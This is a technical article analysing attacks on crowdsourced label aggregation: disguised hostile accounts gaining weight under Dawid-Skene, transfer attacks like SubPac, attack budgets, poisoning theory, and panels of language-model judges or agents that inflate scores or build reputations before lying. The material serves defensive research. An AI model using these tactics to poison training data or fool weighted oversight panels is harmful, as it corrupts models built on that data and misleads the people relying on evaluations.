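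| Chance of a wrong label | No hostile votes | Adversary replaces a 0.6 member | Adversary replaces a 0.9 member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.3% | 25.5% | 39.5% |
| Log-odds weights | 7.3% | 12.5% | 41.7% |

In this group, weighting halves the chance that a poorly rated account decides the label and barely increases the chance that a highly rated one does. The comparison would favour weighting less if one account outweighed all the others, as in the example with three annotators at 0.7. It also assumes that the adversary can't change its weight, an assumption that a later section drops.

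A vote's power isn't always proportional to its weight. In one of Kaniovski's examples, four members have weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1, and a proposal needs a total of 6 to pass. If all combinations of votes are equally likely, the largest member is pivotal 75% of the time, the two middle members 25% each, and the smallest never. Penrose's limit theorem holds that, under certain conditions, the ratio between two voters' powers approaches the ratio between their weights as the number of voters grows. *LS Penrose's limit theorem* proves some special cases. An item with three or five votes is far from this limit, so a requester needs to work through the combinations to know what an account can do.

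### What raises or lowers the probability

**Item difficulty.** An adversary with one vote out of five controls the label 1.4% of the time on an item where honest accuracy is 0.95, and 43.7% of the time where it is 0.65. If a dataset contains equal numbers of both, average accuracy is 0.8, but the average control probability is 22.6%, higher than the 18.1% in the table. An adversary that can choose its items can raise its chances further by voting only on the hard ones. Chen and colleagues therefore designed their attack to target items on which honest annotators disagree.

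**Differences between annotators.** Average accuracy doesn't determine how well a majority does. *More, better or different?* (2024) compares three voters who are each right 70% of the time with a group that has the same average but individual accuracies of 1, 1 and 0.1. The second group's majority is never wrong. If an adversary replaces the weak voter in that group, the majority is still always right, but if it replaces a perfect voter, it makes the majority wrong 90% of the time. Over random placements, the adversary succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 51% for the uniform group, so a group whose majority is never wrong without an adversary can be easier to attack.

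With an even number of votes, the tie-breaking rule can greatly affect the adversary's chance of controlling the label. Suppose two of four votes are hostile and p = 0.8. The two honest annotators are both right 64% of the time, which produces a tie. The control probability is 36% if ties go to the right label, 68% if a coin toss settles them and 100% if they go to the adversary's label. A fixed order, such as the alphabetical one in the AI-CROWD protocol, lets an adversary predict how a tie will be settled. Sending tied items to another annotator or an expert avoids this.

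With more than two possible labels, the winner needs only more votes than any other label (plurality). *Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)* (2019) finds that the chance of a correct result again grows with the number of voters, under simplifying assumptions that, according to the paper, probably don't fully hold in practice. With extra labels, honest voters' errors may fall on ones the adversary doesn't want, which makes those errors less useful to it. But they also split the opposing votes, so the adversary may win with less than half the total.

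Suppose two of five votes are hostile and every honest error falls on a different label, none of them the adversary's. The adversary wins outright if at most one of the three honest annotators is right and ties if two are. At p = 0.8, with random tie-breaking, its control probability is 29.6%, well below the 48.8% for two classes. On a hard item with p = 0.4, it is 79%. If honest annotators tend to make the same mistake and the adversary wants that label, its control probability is close to the two-class value.

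**Correlated honest errors.** When honest annotators tend to be right or wrong together, close votes are rarer and a lone hostile vote is less often pivotal. Suppose all honest annotators share a single answer on half the items and vote independently on the rest. With p = 0.8 and five votes, the chance of a wrong label changes as follows:

| Hostile votes out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
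| Independent honest errors | 5.8% | 18.1% | 48.8% | 100% |
| Shared answer on half the items | 12.9% | 19.0% | 34.4% | 100% |

Without hostile votes, the crowd makes more than twice as many errors, but the first two hostile votes together add only 21.5 points instead of 43. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* describes an extreme case in which everyone always votes the same way, so accuracy stays at p however many people vote. A hostile minority would then have no effect.

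Kaniovski also concludes that positive correlation among the other voters lowers an independent voter's power. In *Measuring Voting Power in Games with Correlated Votes Using Bahadur's Parametrisation*, Kaniovski and Das (2014) simulated every possible voting game with up to six players and found that the two standard measures of voting power tend to be too high when votes are positively correlated. The size of the effect depends on more than the correlation between pairs of votes. With five votes, p = 0.8 and a correlation of 0.2, Kaniovski's formula gives a 5.8% chance of being pivotal, down from 15.4% under independence. If the same correlation comes from annotators sharing one answer on a fifth of the items, the chance is 12.3%. A requester who has measured only pairwise correlation can't tell which figure is closer to the true chance.

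### Threshold and proportional influence

The results so far are for hard labels, where a hostile vote has no effect unless it takes the total past the threshold. If the requester trains on vote shares instead, every hostile vote moves the training target. Replacing an honest vote with a hostile one lowers the right label's expected share by p/n. With five votes and p = 0.8, each of the first three hostile votes lowers the share by 16 points, from 0.80 to 0.64, 0.48 and 0.32. The same three votes lower the chance of a correct hard label by 12.3, 30.7 and 51.2 points.

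The two kinds of label differ much more when each item gets many votes. With 21 votes, the first hostile vote lowers the expected share by 3.8 points but raises the chance of a wrong hard label by only 0.16 points. Hard labels therefore protect well against a few hostile votes among many, but they can fail completely once the adversary has a majority. Vote shares shift a little with every hostile vote, but they still partly reflect the honest votes even when most votes are hostile.

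Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, tested both kinds of output. They trained 100 image classifiers, each about 85% to 90% accurate, to detect whether a picture belonged to a given class, then added hostile voters that always opposed the honest majority. Majority vote remained about 96% accurate. Averaging the votes worked well with a few hostile voters, but its squared error grew sharply as more were added. The results differ because hostile votes can reduce the right label's share without making it lose. If 90 of 100 honest voters are right and 50 hostile ones join them, the right label still wins by 90 to 60, but its share falls from 0.9 to 0.6. When the added voters answered at random instead, all the methods generally did better.

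Guo and Kong also tried following one randomly chosen voter. This produces a hard label, but the chance that it is right equals the right label's share of the votes, so hostile votes have influence in proportion to their share. The method did poorly, especially as the number of hostile voters grew. A requester who collects several votes and keeps one at random also loses the protection of a threshold.

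With a fixed number of votes, a hostile vote changes the vote share by the same amount whether or not the item is close, but it changes a soft label from a probability model most on close items. Suppose the requester assumes five independent annotators with accuracy 0.8, so that each vote multiplies the odds by four. Five votes for the right label give it a probability of 0.999. If one of the five annotators becomes hostile, the vote share drops from 1.0 to 0.8, but the odds are still 64 to 1 and the probability is 0.985. If the vote was three to two for the right label, changing one vote from right to wrong also lowers the vote share by 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.4, but it cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.2. Hard labels are also most affected on close items, but with the soft label the training target still records that the decision was close.

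## How an adversary gains weight in a reliability-weighted vote

The previous section kept annotators' weights fixed, but a requester usually has to estimate them, often from how well each annotator agrees with the rest of the crowd. An account that always lies therefore loses its weight, but one that lies about a few items and labels the others correctly can keep its weight and use it to support its false labels. This tactic is known as disguise.

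### How much weight a selective liar keeps

Suppose the requester's estimates are accurate and the account is right whenever it isn't lying. If it lies on 10% of its items, its log-odds weight is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, well above the 1.39 of an honest annotator who is right 80% of the time. If it lies on 20%, its weight is 1.39, the same as the honest annotator's. At 50% its weight is zero, and above that it is negative.

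An account that lies less often gains more weight for each lie but tells fewer of them. In this simple model, the number of lies multiplied by the weight of each is greatest when the account lies on about a fifth of its items. Tahmasebian and colleagues, whose comparison of aggregation rules appears in a later section, also found that an intermediate level of disguise did the most damage.

An adversary needs correct answers to disguise its accounts as honest annotators. It can get them by labelling the items itself, which takes as long as honest labelling and leads to some mistakes. If it can see the other votes, it can also copy the crowd's answers, and its accounts may then agree with the final labels more often than any honest annotator does.

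### How winning lies change the weights

When a hostile account's false label becomes the final label, a rule that estimates reliability from agreement with the final labels counts it as correct and counts the honest annotators' right answers as mistakes. The hostile account gains weight and the honest annotators lose it, so its next false label is more likely to become final.

Suppose three honest annotators and two hostile accounts vote on the same 100 items. The honest annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The hostile accounts are also right on 80 items, but they vote identically, so they give the same wrong label on each of the other 20. The requester starts with a majority vote, measures how often each annotator agreed with the resulting labels, converts those rates into log-odds weights and runs the vote again with them.

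Under majority vote, each lie wins with probability 0.488, so about 10 of the 20 succeed. The requester therefore estimates an accuracy of 0.89 for the hostile accounts and 0.79 for the honest annotators. This gives the two hostile accounts a combined weight of 4.21, compared with 3.95 for the three honest annotators, and all 20 lies win the second vote. When the requester estimates accuracy again, the hostile accounts appear perfectly accurate and the estimate for the honest annotators falls to 0.68.

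The takeover depends on the hostile accounts being right about the other 80 items. If they had to judge those items themselves and their shared answers were right 80% of the time, the first reliability estimates would be 0.81 for them and 0.77 for the honest annotators. Those weights produce the same labels as majority vote, so the process stops there and about half the lies still fail. Dawid-Skene uses probabilities and separate error rates for each label, so its numbers would differ, but it also alternates between estimating labels and weights.

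### What disguised accounts did to Dawid-Skene labels

Miao and colleagues tested how far an adversary could exploit this loop. Their simulated adversary adds accounts to an existing crowd and chooses votes that maximise

(number of final labels changed) + λ × (sum of the hostile accounts' estimated α and β)

α and β are the two Dawid-Skene accuracies from the first section, one for each true label, and λ sets how much disguise counts relative to changed labels. The experiments used λ = 1. An account's α and β add up to at most 2, so for two accounts the second term equals at most four changed labels. If the hostile accounts end up with high estimated accuracies, it is probably mainly because a good record helps them change labels.

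The adversary knows the aggregation rule and sees every honest vote, but it can't choose which items its accounts vote on. In the main experiment, each hostile account votes on as many randomly chosen items as the average honest annotator labelled. Miao and colleagues compared this attack with two simpler ones, one in which hostile accounts vote at random and one in which they always vote against the label Dawid-Skene would otherwise choose.

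The experiments used three datasets, each with two possible labels. In one, voters judged whether the smile in a photograph shows real enjoyment (a Duchenne smile). It has 2,134 items with about 8 votes each. The others are the product pairs and company reviews from the first section, with 3 and 20 votes per item. With 27% hostile accounts, the disguised attack changed nearly half of the smile labels but at most about 2% of the review labels. The product pairs fell in between. The simpler attacks changed fewer labels in every case, and few of the smile labels even with 27% hostile accounts.

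Hostile accounts cast the same share of the votes on every dataset, so the difference between datasets must come from the honest votes. The number of votes per item can't be the only reason, because the product pairs had fewer than the smiles and still changed less. Smiles are probably harder to judge. The product pairs and reviews make a fairer comparison, since honest annotators are about 79% accurate on both. Of those two, the dataset with 20 votes per item was affected much less than the one with 3.

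On the smile dataset, two hostile accounts with 250 votes each changed more than 10% of the labels, or over 213 items, although they added less than 3% to the number of votes. Some of those items may have received no hostile vote, because a change in an honest annotator's weight affects every item that person labelled.

Miao and colleagues also found that, when 5% of accounts were hostile, Dawid-Skene gave the disguised accounts high reliability estimates (α and β) compared with honest annotators. It gave very low estimates to accounts that always lied and estimates near 0.5 to those that voted at random.

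For these results, Miao and colleagues counted the final labels that the attack changed without checking them against the truth, so a wrong label that the attack corrected counts as a success. If 20% of the labels were wrong beforehand and the attack changed half of all labels regardless of whether they were right, the error rate would rise to 50%, not 70%. Corrections could make up a larger share of the changes than in this example, because close votes and existing mistakes both tend to occur on hard items.

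### Attacking an unknown rule

Chen and colleagues designed their attack, SubPac, for an adversary that doesn't know which rule the requester uses. The adversary picks a rule it does know, called the substitute, plans its votes as if the requester used that rule, and hopes they also work against the real one. Unlike the adversary in the smile experiment, it can also choose which items to vote on. It tries to change as many final labels as possible with a fixed number of votes, while keeping those votes close to the labels the substitute would have produced without an attack.

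Chen and colleagues measured success as the share of previously right final labels that became wrong, so corrections don't count. They planned attacks using four substitutes and tested each against eight rules. Five hostile accounts joined each crowd, saw all the honest votes and each voted on half the items. The results for majority vote and Dawid-Skene were:

| Dataset (honest votes per item) | Planned for majority vote, used on majority vote | Planned for majority vote, used on Dawid-Skene | Planned for Dawid-Skene, used on majority vote | Planned for Dawid-Skene, used on Dawid-Skene |
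|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events (10) | 38.3% | 0% | 22.0% | 26.7% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (10) | 26.0% | 0.4% | 19.4% | 31.0% |
| Company reviews (20) | 11.3% | 0% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Product pairs (3) | 54.5% | 5.8% | 47.3% | 93.5% |

Attacks planned for majority vote almost always failed against Dawid-Skene, presumably because the adversary's accounts gave false labels too consistently to keep their weight. Attacks planned for Dawid-Skene worked against both rules. Hiding the rule therefore protects a requester who uses Dawid-Skene against an adversary who assumes majority vote, but the adversary can plan for Dawid-Skene instead.

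The last two columns compare the effect of the same hostile votes under different rules. Dawid-Skene did worse than majority vote on all four datasets, and on the product pairs the hostile votes flipped nearly twice as many of its correct labels as they did under majority vote. The loop between labels and weights would explain this, although the comparison is slightly uneven because the two rules don't start with the same set of correct labels.

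Chen and colleagues recommend Dawid-Skene and ZenCrowd as substitutes because attacks planned for them transfer well to other rules. The advantage of these attacks is mostly that they work more consistently. Averaged over all eight rules, attacks planned for majority vote succeeded more often on two of the four datasets (45% versus 26% for order of events, and 57% versus 55% for the product pairs), but those attacks failed completely against some rules. An attack planned for the rule in use may not be the most damaging one. On the sentence dataset, votes planned for ZenCrowd made 72% of Dawid-Skene's correct labels wrong, compared with 31% for votes planned for Dawid-Skene.

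The five accounts made up only 3% to 6% of each crowd, but each voted on half the items, so together they cast about 20% of all votes on the first two datasets, 11% on the reviews and 45% on the product pairs. Under majority vote, five hostile accounts voting on the same half of the product pairs would always outvote the three honest votes on each pair, so a success rate around 50% is unsurprising.

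The exact figures also need caution. In a separate test against Dawid-Skene, five accounts each voted on up to 40% of the items instead of 50%. The success rate on the event-ordering task appears to have stayed below 6%, compared with 26.7% in the table. The small difference in votes seems unlikely to explain the gap.

### How much the adversary needs to see

Success rates were far lower when the adversary saw the honest votes on only 30% of the items and voted only on those. Chen and colleagues attacked a weighted vote using Dawid-Skene as the substitute for it, with five hostile accounts on each of three datasets and one account on the product pairs. The attack made between 0.16% and 1.84% of the right labels wrong, which is at most about 8 of 462 labels for order of events, 11 of 800 for sentences, 2 of 1,000 for reviews and 25 of 8,315 for product pairs.

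When the adversary could see all the honest votes, the same substitute had succeeded 12% to 48% of the time against the same rule. But the hostile accounts also cast fewer votes in the limited test, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from seeing less. Miao and colleagues varied only the share of items whose honest votes the adversary could see, from 30% to 100%. Their attack's lead over the simpler ones was larger when the adversary saw more, but even at 30% it was ahead and its accounts had high estimated reliability.

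### Whether hostile accounts look better than honest ones

Chen and colleagues state that, on average, hostile accounts appear even more able than honest annotators. They tested this with gold questions, using two hostile accounts per dataset:

| Dataset | Hostile accounts' accuracy | Honest annotators' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 0.754 | 0.840 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.741 | 0.835 |
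| Company reviews | 0.869 | 0.795 |
| Product pairs | 0.905 | 0.786 |

The hostile accounts look better on two datasets and worse on the other two, and the averages over all four are nearly equal, at 0.817 and 0.814. But an account doesn't need to look better than average to avoid suspicion. Each test had only ten gold questions, so the score of an annotator who is right 80% of the time typically varies by about 13 points through luck. A single test would therefore be unlikely to separate an accuracy of 0.75 from one of 0.84.

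Chen and colleagues also tested accounts that followed the earlier attack by Miao and colleagues and found that they did much worse than honest annotators on gold questions. The high reliability that Miao and colleagues reported was measured against a different standard. Gold questions compare votes with the truth, whereas Dawid-Skene compares them with estimated labels that the attack has already corrupted. The hostile accounts in the worked example above would score about 80% on gold questions while having perfect estimated reliability in the weighted vote. A large gap between the two measures could therefore be a warning sign.

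### How realistic these attacks are

Both attacks need the adversary to see honest votes before casting its own. Miao and colleagues suggest that it could eavesdrop on the traffic between annotators and the server. Websites normally encrypt that traffic today, so the adversary is again more likely to be an insider. The hostile accounts also have to vote after most or all other people. On a platform that closes an item once it has enough votes, an account that waits may be too late to vote.

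In both studies, researchers added simulated hostile votes to finished datasets rather than testing a live platform. The datasets have two possible labels and at most 8,315 items, and most were first published between 2008 and 2012. A requester who checked how many items each account had labeled would probably notice some of the attackers. In the test with five accounts on the product pairs, each hostile account voted on about 4,150 pairs, while the average honest annotator voted on 142.

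These limits apply less to an insider who can see votes and assign work. An adversary with a narrower aim also may not need to change thousands of labels. Fang and colleagues developed an attack that targets the combined values of a few items the adversary chooses, and found it effective even when the adversary knew only part of the honest data.

### Models that learn directly from votes

Some methods train a model on the individual votes instead of the final labels, and estimate the annotators' error rates at the same time. The model's predictions help determine which annotators appear accurate, so if the model learns a lie, the liar could appear more accurate, much as when a lie wins under Dawid-Skene. But a lie about one item may conflict with what the model has learned from similar items, which could reduce the lie's effect.

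The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) warns that colluding annotators can be especially harmful to methods that assume independent errors. SubPac shares three authors with a 2021 attack on learning from crowds, and newer attacks of this kind appear scarce. Recent work on hostile or unreliable voters has focused more on panels of language models.

### Weighted panels of model judges

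Researchers now use similar weights to combine scores from several language models that judge other models' answers. *AGORA* (2026), for example, learns each judge's weight from the scores alone and shrinks the weights of uninformative judges towards zero.

In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) weighted judges by their agreement with the panel. They added three bad judges to a panel of four: one gave random scores, one always gave the same score and one rated good answers low. The correlation between the panel's plain average and the reference scores fell from 0.238 to 0.126. The weighted average gave the bad judges almost no weight and kept a correlation of 0.228. But when five judges with the same systematic error joined four competent ones, the five received all the weight and the panel's ranking was reversed.

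Apartsin and Aperstein didn't test a judge that falsifies only some of its scores. A judge that scored most models honestly and inflated only one model's scores would still agree with the panel most of the time, so it would probably keep much of its weight.

Judges can also form a bloc without hostile intent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth only 2 to 2.5. Weighting the judges, whether by Dawid-Skene or by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have reached, even with access to the right labels.

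Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, point out that judges' scores alone can't show whether they agree because an answer is good or because they all like its length or formatting. Their method deliberately changes superficial features like these to measure how much they affect the judges, then reduces their influence on the final score. It improved accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points over existing methods on tasks with binary or preference labels. An adversary whose judge shared the panel's bias could gain weight by agreeing with the other judges, without judging quality well.

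In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026), Tian, Ding and colleagues simulated a network where independent operators run the judges. They raised a judge's weight whenever its score was within 5 points of the panel's on a 10-point scale. Honest judges typically differed from the panel by only 1 or 2 points, so a judge could shift its scores substantially and still gain weight. When 80% of judges were hostile and deliberately scored too low, the average reward for the models being judged fell by 52.2% under the weighted average and 52.1% under the plain one. That many hostile judges would overwhelm almost any rule, but the weights also made no difference when hostile judges distorted scores only some of the time. Tian and colleagues partly blame the loop between scores and weights, in which the panel's score depends on the same weights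 it is used to update. They suggest occasionally including items with more reliable supervision.

A hostile participant can also build a good record first and start lying later. If votes are weighted by the log-odds of each participant's estimated accuracy, and seven honest participants are each right 80% of the time, three hostile ones can outvote them all once their own estimated accuracy passes about 96%. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this strategy with ten language-model agents, three of them hostile, on 100 programming tasks. Its method checks each new answer as well as the agent's record, and limits the influence of agents built on the same model. It solved 79% to 83% of the tasks, compared with 78% to 82% for the best of seven other methods in each test. One percentage point is a single task, and the range of scores was narrow, so the experiment is weak evidence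 of how much damage a built-up reputation can do or how well the method prevents it.

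## From votes to corrupted labels across a dataset: the effective budget

Suppose 200 annotators label 10,000 items, with five votes on each item, so each annotator casts 250 of the 50,000 votes. An adversary with ten accounts controls 5% of the votes. If the platform assigns items at random, the adversary's 2,500 votes fall on about 2,260 items, or 23% of the dataset. These votes make about 350 more final labels wrong than honest votes would, or 3.5% of all labels.

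An adversary's budget can be measured in accounts (or the money that buys them), votes, items touched or final labels corrupted. Studies of attacks use these four measures almost interchangeably, so "5% poisoning" may refer to any of them. Miao and colleagues report the share of accounts that are hostile. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report the share of labels the adversary changes, assuming it can change them. The shares can differ greatly within one experiment. In the attack by Chen and colleagues, the adversary's five accounts made up at most 6% of each crowd but cast 45% of the votes on one dataset.

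Only corrupted labels reach the model. The effective budget is the number of them that an adversary can expect from its votes:

E = Σ [Cᵢ(mᵢ) − Cᵢ(0)], summed over all items i

Here mᵢ is the number of hostile votes on item i, and Cᵢ(mᵢ) is the probability that the item's final label is wrong given that number. Subtracting Cᵢ(0) removes the mistakes the crowd would have made anyway. The sum is correct even if the same honest annotators make mistakes on many items, because expected values add whether or not the outcomes are independent. Correlation between items only makes the actual total less predictable.

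The formula assumes that a hostile vote affects only the item it is cast on. That is true of majority vote and fixed weights, but not of Dawid-Skene, where votes on one item help set the weights given to votes on others. Under such rules, a hostile account may also vote correctly on some items to disguise itself. If it lies on a fifth of its items, 2,500 votes include only 500 lies, but each lie may carry more weight.

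### What 2,500 votes can do

The example also assumes that each item has two possible labels and that a majority of its five votes decides. Every honest vote is right with probability 0.8 on every item, independently of the others. Hostile votes replace honest ones, and the adversary always knows the right label and votes against it. In the earlier table for a single item, one hostile vote raises the chance of a wrong label by 12.3 percentage points compared with none, two raise it by 43.0, and three by 94.2.

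Under random assignment, each vote has a 5% chance of being hostile. On average, 2,036 items receive one hostile vote, 214 receive two and 12 receive three or more. These groups contribute about 250, 92 and 11 extra wrong labels, or 353 in total. Calculating from average accuracy gives the same total. Making 5% of votes always wrong lowers average accuracy from 0.80 to 0.76, which raises the error rate of a five-vote majority from 5.8% to 9.3%.

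An auditor who searched for items on which one party holds a majority would find only 12, which account for 3% of the damage. The overall error rate would not reveal the manipulation either, because an honest crowd with an accuracy of 0.76 would produce the same rate.

If the adversary can choose which items to vote on, it corrupts the most labels by casting a majority of the votes on each item it targets, because each additional vote on an item raises the chance of a wrong label by more than the one before. Three votes on each of 833 items make all 833 labels wrong. About 48 of them would have been wrong anyway, so the attack adds 785 wrong labels. Two votes on each of 1,250 items would add 538, and one vote on each of 2,500 items only 307.

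**Voting last.** Suppose the adversary can take the fifth slot on any item after seeing the other four votes. Four honest votes split two to two on 15.4% of items, so one vote decides the label on 1,536 items. An honest fifth annotator would have got 80% of these right, so the adversary adds 1,229 wrong labels. It casts only one vote per item and has 964 votes left over. If it could also take the last two slots on some items where the first three votes favour the right label by two to one, the spare votes would add about 430 more wrong labels.

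| | Random assignment | Free choice of items | Voting last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile votes cast | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,536 |
| Items touched | 2,262 | 833 | 1,536 |
| Items with a hostile majority | 12 | 833 | 0 |
| Extra wrong labels | 353 | 785 | 1,229 |
| Extra wrong labels per vote cast | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Extra wrong labels if the adversary is itself right only 80% of the time | 268 | 618 | 922 |

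Voting last gains 0.49 labels per vote held, rather than per vote cast, which is still the most of the three. The number of items touched is a poor guide to the damage, since random assignment touches the most items and corrupts the fewest labels. In the last row, the adversary is no longer assumed to know the right answers, so it has to judge each item itself. When it misjudges one, its "lie" supports the right label.

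If the adversary took the last slot on 2,500 random items but couldn't decline any of them, it would gain only 307 labels, the same as if it had voted blind.

Under random assignment, the adversary's gain also grows faster than its number of votes. Doubling its share to 10% raises the gain from 353 labels to about 800, because more of its votes land on the same items.

### What changes the yield

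Collecting more votes per item weakens the same 2,500 hostile votes. Under random assignment, the adversary gains 714 labels with three votes per item, 353 with five and 191 with seven. An adversary that chooses its items loses less, because the votes needed for a majority only rise from two to four. It gains 1,120 labels with three votes per item and 604 with seven. Going from three votes to seven removes 73% of the damage under random assignment and 46% when the adversary chooses its items. In both cases, the requester has to collect 40,000 more votes.

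An adversary limited to one vote per item gains most on hard items, but one who can cast most of the votes on an item gains most on easy ones. Suppose honest annotators are right 95% of the time on half the items and 65% of the time on the rest. One hostile vote out of five then raises the chance of a wrong label by 20.2 percentage points on a hard item and 1.3 on an easy one. Controlling the majority on 833 items adds 832 wrong labels if the items are all easy but only 637 if they are all hard, because many of the hard items would have been labeled wrong anyway. A requester who rechecks only the items that people find difficult could therefore miss an adversary with enough votes to take over easy ones. Close votes on items that should be easy would be a better sign of that attack.

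Money is the hardest budget to convert into votes, because the requester pays for hostile votes like any others, so an adversary can recover part of what the accounts cost, and an insider may pay nothing. The conversion from votes to labels depends only on the crowd and the rules, so a requester can estimate it without knowing anything about the adversary's finances.

### Attempts needed for a fixed number of labels

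Some attacks need only a fixed number of wrong labels, k. If each attempt to corrupt a label succeeds independently with probability s, the adversary needs k/s attempts on average.

Suppose the adversary wants to corrupt k = 50 labels and each item gets three votes. One hostile vote out of three succeeds 36% of the time, so the adversary needs 50/0.36, or about 139, attempts on average. That average applies only if the adversary can stop at its 50th success, which requires seeing the final labels, and annotators usually don't see them. Without seeing them, the adversary has only a slightly better than even chance of reaching 50 successes in 139 attempts, and it needs about 166 attempts to be 95% sure.

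| Votes per item | Hostile votes per attempt | Chance of a wrong label | Hostile votes for 50 wrong labels, on average | Hostile votes for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 36% | 139 | about 166 |
| 3 | 2 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 | 18.1% | 277 | about 340 |
| 5 | 2 | 48.8% | 205 | about 240 |
| 5 | 3 | 100% | 150 | 150 |

Certain control takes the fewest votes per corrupted label in both halves of the table, but it requires several votes on the same item. Random assignment rarely provides them, so an adversary who can't influence who labels what is mostly limited to the single-vote rows.

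These figures count every wrong label on the attacked items, including those that honest annotators would have got wrong anyway. Controlling one vote out of three raises the chance of a wrong label by only 25.6 percentage points, so if the adversary needs 50 labels that its own votes made wrong, the average number of attempts rises to 195.

Probabilistic control suits an adversary whose targets are interchangeable. If any 50 mislabelled reviews of a certain kind will do, each failure uses up one vote and the adversary moves on to another review. This requires enough suitable reviews. If the dataset contains only 100 and the adversary has one of the three votes on each, its chance of getting at least 50 mislabelled is about 0.3%. If it instead used the same 100 votes to cast two on each of 50 reviews, it would be certain to succeed.

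Corrupting specific items is much harder, because the adversary can't make up for a failure on one item by succeeding on another. The attack by Fang and colleagues is of this kind. If k named items must all receive the wrong label and each does so with probability s, the chance of corrupting all of them is sᵏ. At s = 0.36, that is 13% for two items, 0.6% for five and about 1 in 27,000 for ten. To have a 95% chance of corrupting all of 50 named items, the adversary would need a 99.9% chance on each, which in practice means holding a majority of the votes on every item.

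Random assignment therefore protects items chosen in advance far better than it protects the dataset as a whole. In the 10,000-item example, the adversary corrupts hundreds of labels but can't predict which ones. If it cares only about one category of 1,000 items, it can expect to cast about 250 votes there and cause about 35 extra wrong labels. Its other 2,250 votes don't help, except perhaps as disguise.

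### A measured case: 500 votes

Miao and colleagues added two disguised accounts to the smile dataset. The accounts cast 500 votes, about 3% of the total, and changed more than 10% of the final labels. That is at least 213 labels, or 0.43 per vote, between the figures for free choice (0.31) and voting last (0.80) in the example above. Each account cast 250 votes, which was not unusually many, since the 64 honest annotators averaged 277.

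The adversary also had a mixture of the powers in the example, since its items were assigned at random but it could see all the honest votes. Its votes were added to a full set of honest votes, so it had to outvote them all.

Two accounts that each vote on 250 random items cover about 470 different items, so the number of changed labels was at least 45% of the number of items they voted on. Majority vote could not have changed that many. With eight honest votes on an item, one more vote can reverse the label only if the eight are tied, which happens 4.6% of the time at an accuracy of 0.8 and 27% of the time even if everyone is guessing. The additional changes presumably came from Dawid-Skene, which gave the disguised accounts more weight than a single vote and may have changed labels on items they did not vote on.

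The figure of 0.43 includes all changed labels, though, and some of the changes may have been corrections. If a fifth of the 213 changes were corrections, the attack corrupted about 170 correct labels and fixed about 43 wrong ones, a net gain of about 0.26 wrong labels per vote.

The same experiment also shows that the yield on one dataset is a poor guide to the yield on another. On the 1,000 tweets about companies, each with 20 honest votes, three hostile accounts cast up to 700 votes each and changed at most about 2% of the labels, which is about 20 labels for 2,100 votes, or 0.01 per vote. On the product pairs, six accounts with up to 500 votes each changed at most about 8% of 8,315 labels, or roughly 0.2 per vote. Hostile accounts made up about 3% of the crowd in all three cases, yet the yield per vote differed by a factor of 40 or more.

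### Random access and free choice in learning theory

Learning theorists have studied a similar difference for training examples since the 1980s. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses it to separate noise from poisoning. Random assignment of items resembles noise, where chance decides which examples the adversary may tamper with and there is no fixed budget. Free choice of items resembles poisoning, where the adversary has a budget and picks the examples itself.

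The theory concerns how much tampering a learner can tolerate and still, with high probability, produce a model whose error rate on clean data is below a target ε. In the malicious noise model, which Leslie Valiant introduced, each example has probability η of being one the adversary can replace, both input and label. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee success once η reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 10%, the limit is 9.1%.

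The proof uses two candidate rules that agree on one common input and disagree on a rare one, which makes up a share ε of the data. Whenever it can, the adversary submits the rare input with the wrong label. At the limit, the learner sees that input with each label equally often and can't tell which rule is true, no matter how much data it collects.

Hostile annotators can't normally do this, because they choose labels and not inputs. When chance picks the examples and the adversary may change only their labels, the outlook is much better. Diochnos presents a result by Sloan for a learner that picks, from a finite list containing the true rule, the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. It succeeds for any η below one half, provided that the number of examples is at least

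2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

where H is the number of rules on the list and δ is the accepted chance of failure. To see why, imagine first that the adversary flips every label it can. With enough data, the true rule still disagrees with fewer labels than any bad rule does. If the adversary now leaves one of those labels alone, the true rule gains a point, and a bad rule can gain at most the same. Lying selectively therefore never closes the gap.

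In the 10,000-item example with random assignment, the wrong-label rate rises from 5.8% to 9.3%, which raises the number of examples that guarantees success by about 18%. This comparison assumes that all items are equally difficult. If some are harder, the chance of a wrong label varies with the input. This is called Massart noise, and it can be considerably harder to learn from. The comparison also assumes that training searches a complete list of rules for the best fit, which real methods rarely do.

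The protection disappears when the adversary can choose which labels to flip, even in this simple setting. Diochnos gives an example where each input is a string of zeros and ones and the right label depends only on the number of ones. For each count, the learner predicts whichever label is more common for that count in the training data. An adversary that flips slightly more than half the labels for certain counts makes the learned rule wrong on every input with those counts. With a large enough sample, flipping a little over ε/2 of all labels produces an error rate of ε. A 10% error rate therefore requires flipping little more than 5% of the labels, whereas an adversary with random access to whole examples needed to corrupt 9.1% of them.

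An adversary needs just over half the votes on an item to control its label, and just over half the labels in a group of similar items to control what the model learns about that group. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 items belong to the groups under attack. The crowd would mislabel about 58 of them without any interference. Casting a majority of the votes on about 470 of them takes roughly 1,410 votes and raises the expected number of wrong labels to 500. In this artificial case, 2.8% of the votes corrupt 4.4% of the labels, and a few more votes make the model wrong on 10% of inputs.

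### Tampering without wrong labels

In another model, p-tampering, the adversary also has random access. It can replace each example with independent probability p, but every replacement must carry its correct label. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, studies what such an adversary can still achieve by choosing which correctly labeled examples the learner sees. The adversary knows the examples so far but not future ones.

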